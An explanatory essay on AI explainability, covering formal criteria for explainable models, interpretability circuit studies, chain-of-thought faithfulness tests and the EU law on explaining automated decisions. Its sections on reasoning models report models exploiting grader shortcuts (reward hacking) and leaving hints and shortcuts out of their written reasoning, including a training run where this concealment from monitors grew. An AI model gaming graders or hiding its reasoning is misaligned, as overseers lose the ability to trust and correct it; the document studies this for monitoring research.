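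Computational difficulty doesn't measure whether the audience can understand an explanation. Suppose a lender replaces its three conditions with 1,001 and approves anyone who meets at least 501. For an applicant who meets them all, a computer finds the smallest sufficient reason almost instantly, but it lists 501 conditions. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) mentions the general view that people can understand only explanations with a reasonably small number of features. Researchers in this field accept that view, which is why they look for the smallest reasons, but even a smallest reason can be far too long. The lender could explain the whole model by saying, "You need to meet at least 501 of these 1,001 conditions," but none of the four queries would produce that sentence.

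Barceló and colleagues "do not claim" to have found the definitive meaning of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people. They say they are studying how well a formal measure matches common beliefs about which models are interpretable. A match is not independent evidence that those beliefs are right, because they were the standard for judging the measure. Some later papers are less careful. *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, for example, treats a model as interpretable if a computer can produce an explanation efficiently.

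Using the results only to check whether an explanation can be computed in practice fits the meaning of "explainable" better. A lender cannot give an exact answer that would take 36 years to compute. Before promising to tell every rejected applicant the smallest change that would reverse the decision, the lender should find out whether it can compute that change for its own model. If it can, it still has to test whether applicants understand the answer.

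## Can a checked account of every part serve as the test?

A lender may be able to compute a correct reason for every rejection and still have no account of how its model works as a whole. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a test of the whole model. They keep their 2021 definition, in which a good explanation is accurate, understandable to its audience and fit for its purpose. To show that a model is inherently explainable, its developer gives an account of every part and every combination of parts, with evidence that others can check.

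### Claims, evidence and coverage

The developer starts by drawing the model as a graph of operations. The inputs, calculations and outputs are the nodes, and arrows show where each result goes next. The developer can draw regressions, decision trees and neural networks this way.

She then writes *annotations*, each of which contains:

- a part of the model, meaning some of its nodes and arrows
- a claim about what that part does
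- evidence that the claim is true.

The evidence can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the part and recording what changes. It has to show that the claim is true of the model, but not that the model itself is accurate. The audience has to accept that kind of evidence but need not follow all of it. Merry and colleagues compare the audience to a patient who understands that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart but leaves the clinical trials to pharmacologists. A list of feature attributions is not an annotation because it contains no claim about how the model works, although it could be evidence for such a claim.

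Besides annotating each part, the developer writes annotations that explain how parts combine, ending with one that covers the whole model. Without these, a reader who knows that one part computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure still doesn't know whether the model adds the two results or multiplies them. The account has *structural coverage* if it explains every node, and *compositional coverage* if it explains every combination.

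A model is *explainable* if such an account exists, and *explained* once somebody has produced and verified it. Partial progress can be measured by the share of nodes an account covers. Suppose an input feeds two intermediate steps, which both feed the output. An account of only one route covers two of the four nodes, because it omits one step and one of the input's two arrows. Merry and colleagues warn against relying on such percentages, since it is hard to know in advance which parts matter most.

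### Regressions and trees, small and large

Suppose the lender adds a fifth input to its loan regression, giving applicants half a point for every £1,000 of savings. Five annotations describe the inputs. One is that each missed payment takes off 12 points, and the evidence is the weight of −12. A sixth annotation is that the score is 20 plus the five contributions. Anyone who can read the formula can check all six, so the model is explained to that audience.

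A regression with 10,000 inputs needs 10,000 annotations of the same kind, plus one stating that the contributions are summed. Merry and colleagues call that last annotation formally valid but empty, because it adds little beyond the fact that the model is linear. A better account would sort the inputs into groups, such as income, debts and payment history, and explain how the groups combine. But if software generated the inputs, there may be no meaningful groups. Merry and colleagues conclude that a regression this large is most likely not explainable in any useful sense.

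"All inputs add up" is still useful for some purposes. It means that no input changes the effect of another, so an applicant can look up one input's weight and know exactly how changing that input would affect her score, whatever her other 9,999 inputs are. Neural networks rarely allow this. But someone who wants to know what kinds of applicant the model favours learns nothing from the sentence.

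For a decision tree, the developer annotates each path from the first question to a result. The lender's tree for approving people who meet two of three conditions has six paths. The annotation for one path is that the model approves anyone who meets the income and debt conditions. Another annotation combines the paths by explaining that exactly one applies to each applicant and determines the result. Merry and colleagues call this simple and comprehensible, and conclude that their criterion confirms the common view that trees are explainable.

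But "exactly one path applies" is also true of a tree with 10,000 paths. It only means that the model is a tree, just as "all inputs add up" only means that the model is linear, so if that makes one description empty, the other is empty too. As Lipton noted, a single case can be easy to follow even in an enormous tree (about 14 questions, if 10,000 paths are of similar length), but the criterion is about the whole model. A huge tree needs meaningful groups, such as a branch for people with no credit history, as much as a huge regression does.

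### The PREDICT heart-risk model

Merry and colleagues apply the criterion to PREDICT, which about a third of New Zealand's primary-care practices use. It estimates the risk that someone aged 30 to 74 will have a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years. It has 12 predictors and three interaction terms, which let the effect of one predictor depend on another. Women and men have separate weights. The formula is

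risk = 1 − S₀^exp(η)

where η is a weighted sum of the person's details and S₀ is the chance that a reference person has no such event in five years. The reference woman is European, lives in an area of middling deprivation, has never smoked, takes none of the listed medicines and has none of the listed conditions. Her age, blood pressure and cholesterol are average. For her, η is 0 and S₀ is 0.9832, so her risk is 1.7%. Each extra year of age adds 0.0756 to η. If she were ten years older, η would be 0.756 and her risk 3.5%.

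The account consists of 17 annotations. Twelve describe the predictors, four describe groups of them (demographics; measurements such as blood pressure; smoking and illnesses; and medicines), and one describes the whole model. Some are informative. According to the diabetes annotation, the disease roughly doubles a person's risk at 40 but raises it by less than half at 70.

The interaction terms have no annotations of their own. Merry and colleagues include them in the annotations for the predictors:

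| Interaction | Annotations that include it | Times counted in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Age and diabetes | Diabetes | 1 |
| Age and blood pressure | Blood pressure | 1 |
| Blood-pressure medicine and blood pressure | Blood pressure; blood-pressure medicine | 2 |

A term can go in any annotation, as long as the total counts it once. The appendix states that the last interaction appears in two annotations, but the overall annotation still adds both. Suppose a man takes blood-pressure medicine and has a systolic pressure 20 points above average, but otherwise matches the male reference person. His pressure adds 0.328 to η, the medicine adds 0.295, and the interaction subtracts 0.106, which gives a risk of 4.2%. The printed account subtracts 0.106 twice and gives 3.8%.

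The annotations contain other mistakes. One puts ex-smokers' risk 15–25% higher than that of people who never smoked, but the evidence printed below it gives 8–9%. Another describes all the demographic effects as statistically significant, although the annotation for family history describes that effect as not significant in women.

The annotation for blood-pressure medicine has a different problem. It says that people who take the medicine have a 30–40% higher risk because doctors prescribe it to patients already at risk. This claim about patients and doctors is very plausible, but the only evidence given is the model's weights, which can show that the model assigns these patients a higher risk but not why they have one.

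All these mistakes are easy to correct, so PREDICT very probably meets the criterion. But the printed account is partly wrong, so by the paper's distinction the model is explainable but not yet explained. Merry and colleagues produced the first draft with an AI tool in under 20 minutes and spent about two hours refining it. They then checked every claim against the original publications, though the paper leaves the number of hours this took blank. If errors survived that check in a model with 12 predictors, checking a much larger account will be difficult. The format helps, because a reader can find the ex-smoker error by comparing the claim with the evidence below it.

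Merry and colleagues wrote the account for academics who know predictive models. They did not test whether doctors or patients could understand it.

### When nobody has found an account

The paper is inconsistent about whether a model can be explainable without a complete account. In one definition, a model is inherently explainable "iff" (if and only if) such an account exists. But where the paper introduces the criterion, it describes it as sufficient and "not a necessary condition".

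The weaker version is easier to defend, because a good explanation need not explain each part separately. Suppose a tangled neural network takes the lender's three yes-or-no conditions as inputs. The lender could test all eight combinations and prove that the network approves exactly those applicants who meet at least two conditions. That would explain every decision without explaining any neuron. It might also satisfy the criterion if the whole network counted as one part, which the definitions don't clearly rule out.

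Under either version, failing to find an account doesn't prove that none exists. In practice, the criterion can show that a model is explainable, but it can't show that a model is unexplainable. A hospital might still reasonably refuse to use a model until somebody produces an account of it.

Merry and colleagues go further with dense neural networks, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Their example has four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons each and one output, which makes 336 connections. If any set of connections could be a meaningful part, there are 2³³⁶ candidates, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹. They conclude that finding the meaningful ones is intractable.

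The number of sets means only that nobody could examine them all. A regression with 336 inputs also has 336 connections, and so the same number of sets, yet anyone can write its annotations straight from the formula. A search may still succeed if something guides it. Merry and colleagues argue that a sparse network, which has few connections, offers more guidance because the gaps suggest where one part ends and another begins. That is a good reason to expect sparse networks to be easier to explain, but it doesn't prove that dense ones have no account.

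### The audience's part in the verdict

A developer could write a complete account of the dense network today. For each neuron, she could say that it multiplies its inputs by certain weights, adds the products and passes the total through a fixed function, and that each layer sends its results to the next. Every claim would be true, and the network's weights would be the evidence.

Nobody would learn much from this account, and Merry and colleagues would reject it because they require claims that people can comprehend. But if they reject it for that reason, the audience's judgement, rather than coverage, separates the dense network from the five-input regression. Their paper contradicts itself about the 10,000-input regression because of the same problem. It says that the empty account of this regression is well-formed, which makes the model inherently explainable by definition, but later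 says that extremely large regressions are not inherently explainable.

The audience also decides which evidence is good enough. Merry and colleagues accept this, and say that what is tractable is limited to what an author can demonstrate to the audience's satisfaction. The criterion therefore can't replace tests that involve people. It mainly helps by making developers state specific claims that others could disprove, and by revealing which parts of the model they have not explained.

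### Circuits and tests by intervention

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer neural networks, and they have come closest to producing such accounts for language models. They often look for a *circuit*, which is a set of neurons or other components, and the connections between them, that performs a particular task. To test a circuit, they intervene in the network:

- *Sufficiency:* they switch off everything outside the circuit and check that the network can still do the task.
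- *Necessity:* they switch off the circuit and check that the network now fails.

The result can depend on how researchers switch a component off. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing. The model relied on a signal from these neurons, but the signal was nearly the same for every question, so there was no evidence that it contained information specific to Paris.

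Testing components one at a time can also mislead. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2, an early language model, works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They identified three important connections. Removing any one of them left the model's accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. A researcher who removed the connections one at a time would have concluded that none mattered.

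Even a circuit that passes the necessity test may not be very specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of large components, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific, but much less consistent within each task.

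### Networks trained to have few connections

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to read by training small language models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

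One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double.
2. An attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, finds the mark and copies its type to the end.
3. The model outputs the matching mark.

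Gao and colleagues used their account of another circuit to predict a mistake. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and this average determines whether it closes a list with one bracket or two. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the account, because the researchers had not built it to fit those cases.

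However, the accounts cover very little of the models. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreted each by hand in about a day. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the account uses nine. The account explains what those components do in one task, so it would not fully cover them under Merry and colleagues' criterion. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability.

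A readable circuit can also be wrong. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories and largely confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit reached more than 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". This suggests that pruning can assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't normally do.

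In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged" with "him" or "her". Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit could get these right either by matching the gender of the first person mentioned or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. On such sentences, the original model gave the correct word an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it one near zero. These circuits had passed the sufficiency test by using a method that the model could not have been relying on. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. He also switched nodes off by setting them to zero. He thinks that using average values instead, as Gao and colleagues did, may produce more faithful circuits.

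Another method has the same weakness as pruning. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a tool that replaces parts of a network with simpler units and traces circuits through them. In a small model whose workings were known, the tool could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. The resulting account matched the model's behaviour but did not show how the model produced it.

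### Several accounts of one network

If the usual tests are too easy to pass, several incompatible accounts of the same network may pass them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such accounts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. A network could do this by checking that A or B is true and that they are not both true. It could also check for "A without B" and "B without A", and report whether either holds.

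Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this tiny network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each of what their neurons were doing, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. This search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

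As the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. Two circuits each scored 100% on the task of identifying the recipient, although they shared only 96 of their 2,351 connections, or 4.1%. The researchers repeated the search 20 times, with a penalty for reusing connections. The 20 circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 of the 7,382 connections appeared in all of them.

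Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. Drori's explanation also fits their results. The researchers also set everything outside the circuit to zero, so the search may have assembled circuits that the intact model doesn't use. Under either explanation, passing the sufficiency test doesn't show that a circuit is *the* way the model does the task.

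Whether this matters depends on what the account is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any account that lets them do so. An auditor who wants to know which steps led to a decision can't accept two accounts that describe different steps.

Merry and colleagues require only one verified account, so the existence of others doesn't disqualify a model. But their existence does show that matching a model's behaviour is not enough to verify a claim about how the model works. Requiring an account to cover every part of the network would rule out accounts that ignore most of it, but would not settle what each part does. Méloux and colleagues note that the number of possible interpretations grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

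### How much of a language model has an account

Two studies from 2026 attempt to get closer to full coverage. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe single weights. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked an LLM to write a short rule for when the weight matters. One rule was that a weight matters at the words "import" and "from". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance returned.

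The table shows the share of nonzero weights, among those sampled, whose rules reliably passed on new text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count zero weights as trivially interpretable, so a model with 99% of its weights at zero would count as 99% explained before anyone had studied it. The share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule is more informative. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, so they would be only part of an annotation.

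In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided up almost all the working parts of a small dense language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the roughly 39 million parameters that convert text to numbers and back, and split the remaining 24 tables of weights into 38,912 simple pieces that add up to nearly the original weights. Training aimed to make the model need as few pieces as possible for each token (a word or part of a word), and still work even when an adversary chose which unneeded pieces to remove. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and each token needed 205 on average.

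With all the pieces in place, the model predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With the supposedly unneeded pieces removed or weakened, it matched the original after only 8–27%, depending on how they were removed. Measured this way, the loss looks large partly because language models improve slowly late in training. The model's output usually still resembled the original's, but when the adversary had longer to search for damaging combinations, the model's predictions broke down completely, so some pieces that looked unnecessary still mattered. Bushnaq and colleagues say that reproducing the model's behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account.

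They traced how pieces interact in a few behaviours, such as choosing between "his" and "her". To meet Merry and colleagues' criterion, somebody would have to verify a claim about each of the 10,000 pieces and then explain how the pieces combine. Saying that they add up to the model's weights would be true, but it would explain no more than saying "all inputs add up" about a regression with 10,000 inputs.

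## Does a language model explain itself by writing out its reasoning?

Most large language models will produce an explanation in plain English on request, although nobody has a verified account of every part of such a model. An explanation has to be accurate as well as readable. Suppose the lender replaces its neural network with a language model that reads each application, writes a paragraph of reasoning, and then approves or rejects the applicant. The model may seem explainable to a rejected applicant without any of the methods described so far, because she can read the paragraph, but it can be clear and relevant and still be wrong about why the model rejected her.

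### Reasoning before an answer and justification after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on the text before it but not the text after it. A justification written after a decision therefore can't have influenced it. The justification may still be accurate, since the model may respond to the same features of the input when it decides and when it justifies the decision, but nothing guarantees this.

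Reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, usually called a chain of thought, can be part of the computation that produces the answer. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before writing the next one, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it in later steps. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that on hard enough tasks a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory, which gives people a chance to read some of the steps. Earlier models wrote a chain of thought mainly when a prompt asked them to think step by step, but developers now train reasoning models to write one before they answer.

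On an easy question, the model may not need its written reasoning as working memory, so its answer may not depend on that reasoning at all. Even reasoning that the model does use isn't necessarily a good explanation. Attention weights are also part of a model's computation, but researchers came to doubt them as explanations.

Some products show users only a summary of the chain of thought, or only the final answer. *Lie to Me* (Xiong et al., 2026) found that models' internal reasoning may be more faithful than their visible output. A good test result for the chain of thought, the summary or the final answer is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

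### Adding a hint

Researchers usually can't tell by reading a chain of thought whether it leaves something out. They can get around this by adding a cause of their own and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. The lender could run such a test as follows, with invented results:

1. Collect 200 applications that the language model rejects.
2. Run them again unchanged. The model approves 10 this time, because it chooses its words partly at random.
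3. Run them with an extra line: "The branch manager expects to approve this one." The model approves 70.
4. Read the reasoning for those 70 approvals. In 18 cases, it mentions the manager.

About 10 of the 70 approvals would have happened anyway, so the hint about the manager's expectation caused about 60. The reasoning mentions the hint in 18 of the 70, or 26%. If all 18 are among the approvals that the hint caused, the rate is 18 of 60, or 30%. In the other 42 or so, the hint reversed the decision but the reasoning gave different grounds, such as a steady job. The 130 applications that the model still rejected don't count, because the hint did not change their result.

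Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the sample questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". In another, they suggested an answer. Across 13 reasoning tasks, such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported the answer the cue favoured, only one mentioned the cue.

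Those models reasoned step by step only because the prompt asked them to. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models that developers had trained to reason, using multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a professor's opinion. Others implied misconduct, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. These are the shares of cases in which a model used a hint and its reasoning mentioned it:

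| Model | All hints | Hints that implied misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 20% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 29% |

Both models did better than comparable models without this training. *Lie to Me* describes a separate study that also found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the study used only hints that appealed to a user's opinion.

The same kind of model looks almost perfect on a different test. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) added no hints and asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that consistently answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't be giving the real basis for both answers. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself this way in 13% of pairs, compared with only 0.04% for the reasoning version of Claude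 3.7 Sonnet.

The 0.04% and the 25% are compatible because they are shares of different things. The 0.04% is a share of all the question pairs, most of which contained nothing to make the model contradict itself, while the 25% is a share of only the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. A developer who reported that its model's reasoning was "99.96% faithful" would be describing only how rarely one fault appeared on one set of questions.

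### Leaving something out and getting something wrong

Every explanation leaves something out, so written reasoning can omit a hint and still be accurate about the steps it does report. Suppose the lender's model works through an applicant's income and debts, finds the case evenly balanced, and approves it because of the manager's comment. The sentences about income and debts may accurately record those steps even if the comment is missing. On this view, a low score in a hint test shows only that the reasoning is incomplete, which is not enough to call it unfaithful.

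Hints like the manager's comment are also so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made this point in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When they gave models clues that took several steps to decode, the models had to do some of the work in writing, and their reasoning almost always revealed that they were using the clue.

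Some omissions matter more than others. A rejected applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision. If the manager's comment was enough to change it, an explanation that omits the comment gives her the wrong answer, even if every sentence in it is true. Models also sometimes do more than leave the cue out. In Turpin and colleagues' study, the explanations often changed to support the answer that the cue favoured, even though the facts were the same. In Anthropic's study, reasoning that failed to mention a hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to a lack of space.

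Both sides can be right because they have different uses in mind. METR's result is good news for someone who wants to detect a model carrying out a complicated plan, since the plan probably requires written steps. It is much less reassuring for a regulator looking for discrimination, because a model can give lower marks to people from certain postcodes without writing out any steps.

### Editing the reasoning

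A hint test looks for causes that are missing from the text. An editing test checks whether the text that *is* there affects the answer. Suppose the language model applies the lender's old formula to the first applicant and writes

20 + 24 − 20 − 12 + 6 = 18

before rejecting her. A researcher changes the 12 points for a missed payment to 0 and the total to 30, then lets the model continue from there. If it now approves her, the decision depended on the written numbers.

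If it still rejects her, there are at least two possible reasons. The model may have settled on a rejection without using the written sum, or it may have compared the sum with the application, found the error and corrected for it. In the second case the model used the text, but the test result is the same. A written correction would distinguish the two, but models can also reach the right answer after an error without writing a correction. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) studied recoveries with and without a written correction and found that they tend to occur in different circumstances, which suggests that they have different causes.

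This ambiguity affects how to interpret the results for larger models. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) altered the reasoning of 13 models of very different sizes on mathematical problems. Inserting a mathematical error reduced small models' accuracy by 50–60%, but larger models' accuracy by much less. Unnecessary extra steps reduced accuracy by no more than 6% even in the smallest models, and skipped steps reduced small models' accuracy by about 10%. The study tested robustness, and the larger models were more robust. In a test of faithfulness, the same resistance to errors would count against the larger models unless the researcher could show that they had detected the errors.

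In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut a model's written reasoning short, added mistakes to it or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. Unlike the other edits, rewording keeps the meaning, so if the answer stays the same, the model was probably using the meaning rather than the exact words. The answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, so a developer can't test a model on arithmetic and assume that the result holds for loan decisions.

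Even a clear positive result shows only that changing the text changes the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank, cited in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, remark that existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent rather than how it works inside. Tracing how the model uses a written number would require a verified circuit, and so far researchers have found those only for small tasks.

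### Predicting answers to related questions

When a model writes its justification after the answer, there is no earlier text to edit, and the hint test can detect only a failure to mention the hint. Researchers can instead test whether the justification lets a reader predict the model's answers to other questions, a property that *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) called *counterfactual simulatability*. If a model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers are correct.

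The paper defines two measures. *Precision* is the share of a reader's predictions that match the model's answers, counting only the cases in which the explanation lets her make a prediction. *Generality* measures how varied those cases are. Suppose the lender's model writes that it rejected an applicant "because she has missed a payment", and a reader considers 20 altered applications. She can infer a decision for 12 of them and gets nine right:

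precision = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

If all 12 are nearly identical applications with a missed payment, the explanation has low generality, because she can learn little from it about other applicants. An explanation that only repeats the facts of one application could have perfect precision because it applies to almost no other applications.

GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations had low precision, and the ones that people found more plausible were no more precise. The researchers concluded that training models to write explanations people approve of might not improve precision. The small effect of GPT-4's explanations in Hong and Roth's later experiment is consistent with this.

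The rejected applicant wants to know how the model will respond to a different application, and precision comes closer to measuring this than the other tests do. But an explanation can predict well and still give the wrong cause, as with the letters that gave low income as the reason when the network was using postcodes. To detect this, the researcher has to include applications in which low income and a disfavoured postcode don't occur together, such as one from a poor applicant in a postcode that the model favours.

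### Training that changes what the reasoning reveals

These tests apply to a model at one point in its development, and later training can change the result. Developers improve reasoning models through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Models often find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, such as writing a program that passes the grader's checks but doesn't work. In Anthropic's 2025 study, models trained in settings with a planted shortcut learned to use it almost every time, but in most of those settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

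Training may make this worse if the grader can also see the reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from an existing training run, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and was not part of any released model. Over the course of training:

- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
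- Features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the number rose by the same 26%:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model was taking more shortcuts, even though the number mentioned in its reasoning fell from 89 to 80. A search for suspicious words would have suggested an even larger improvement. Google could discover the increase only because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.

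In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that grading the reasoning caused the change, although it comes from one pair of runs. It also shows why rewarding reasoning that reads well can't make a model more explainable. The model can earn the reward by changing what it writes without changing its behaviour, and a reader can't tell from the text whether this has happened.

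Grading a model's reasoning during training doesn't always do measurable harm. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses found no clear loss in how much the reasoning revealed, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough such pressure would cause a loss. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer found the evidence mostly reassuring and wrote that it removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

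Other changes can weaken the evidence without any such mistake. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that newer models solve more problems without visible reasoning, and linked this ability to better pretraining and some changes in architecture. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model. The results suggest that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

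Some experimental models carry their intermediate steps forward as lists of numbers instead of words, which saves computation but leaves no reasoning to read. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) considers tools that could partly replace the missing text, such as programs that detect patterns in a model's internal activity or translate it into words. Such a translation is a post-hoc explanation and would need its own test of faithfulness.

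### Claims that written reasoning can support

The lender can reasonably use its model's reasoning as a warning system. If a paragraph mentions the manager's expectations, an employee should investigate. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to a model's reasoning do better in practical settings than those that see only its actions, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more. It judged leading models to be generally but not perfectly monitorable. A warning system can be useful even if it misses some cases, so the reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful account of every decision.

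The lender can't treat a paragraph of reasoning that mentions no shortcut as proof that nothing went wrong. By the end of Google's run, the model's written reasoning still left out more than a third of the shortcuts it used.

A claim about one written step needs a test of that step. Before claiming that an applicant's debt led to her rejection, the lender should change the debt in her application and see whether the decision changes. To claim that the reasoning includes *all* the important factors, the lender would have to look for omitted ones, for instance by varying her postcode, but it can never test every possibility. Similarly, a good score in a hint test covers only the kinds of hint that the researchers thought to add.

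None of this would justify calling the language model explainable just because it writes out its reasoning. Each paragraph is a local explanation, and an accurate one for one applicant is little evidence that the next applicant's will be accurate. The lender could instead check a narrower claim, such as a paragraph telling an applicant that she would have qualified without the missed payment. The lender can delete the missed payment from her application and run the model 20 times. If the model approves her 19 times, the lender can tell her this with some confidence.

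## What do laws and standards accept as an explanation?

A law can require a company to explain a decision to the person it affects, or it can require the company's model to be explainable. A lender could meet the first requirement without the second by running its neural network with and without an applicant's missed payment and telling her whether the decision changed, even if nobody knows how the network works as a whole. A lender that used a simple formula but refused to tell her anything would meet only the second. European law mostly requires explanations of decisions.

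### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation uses their personal data to make automated decisions. This right applies at least to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

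In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score is itself such a decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make a contract, according to the law firm Arthur Cox in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

The GDPR doesn't specify how much information is enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The firm's information also suggested that her credit was very good,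 which was inconsistent with the refusal.

A court in Vienna had to enforce the 2019 ruling, so it asked an expert what the firm should hand over. The expert listed:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check the firm's account.

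### What the Court required

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It did not adopt the expert's list, but required the explanation to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and to let her understand which of her data the firm used. Sending her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard. But the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the firm from explaining a decision.

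The firm does not have to disclose its whole algorithm. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling the loan applicant that she would have qualified without her missed payment.

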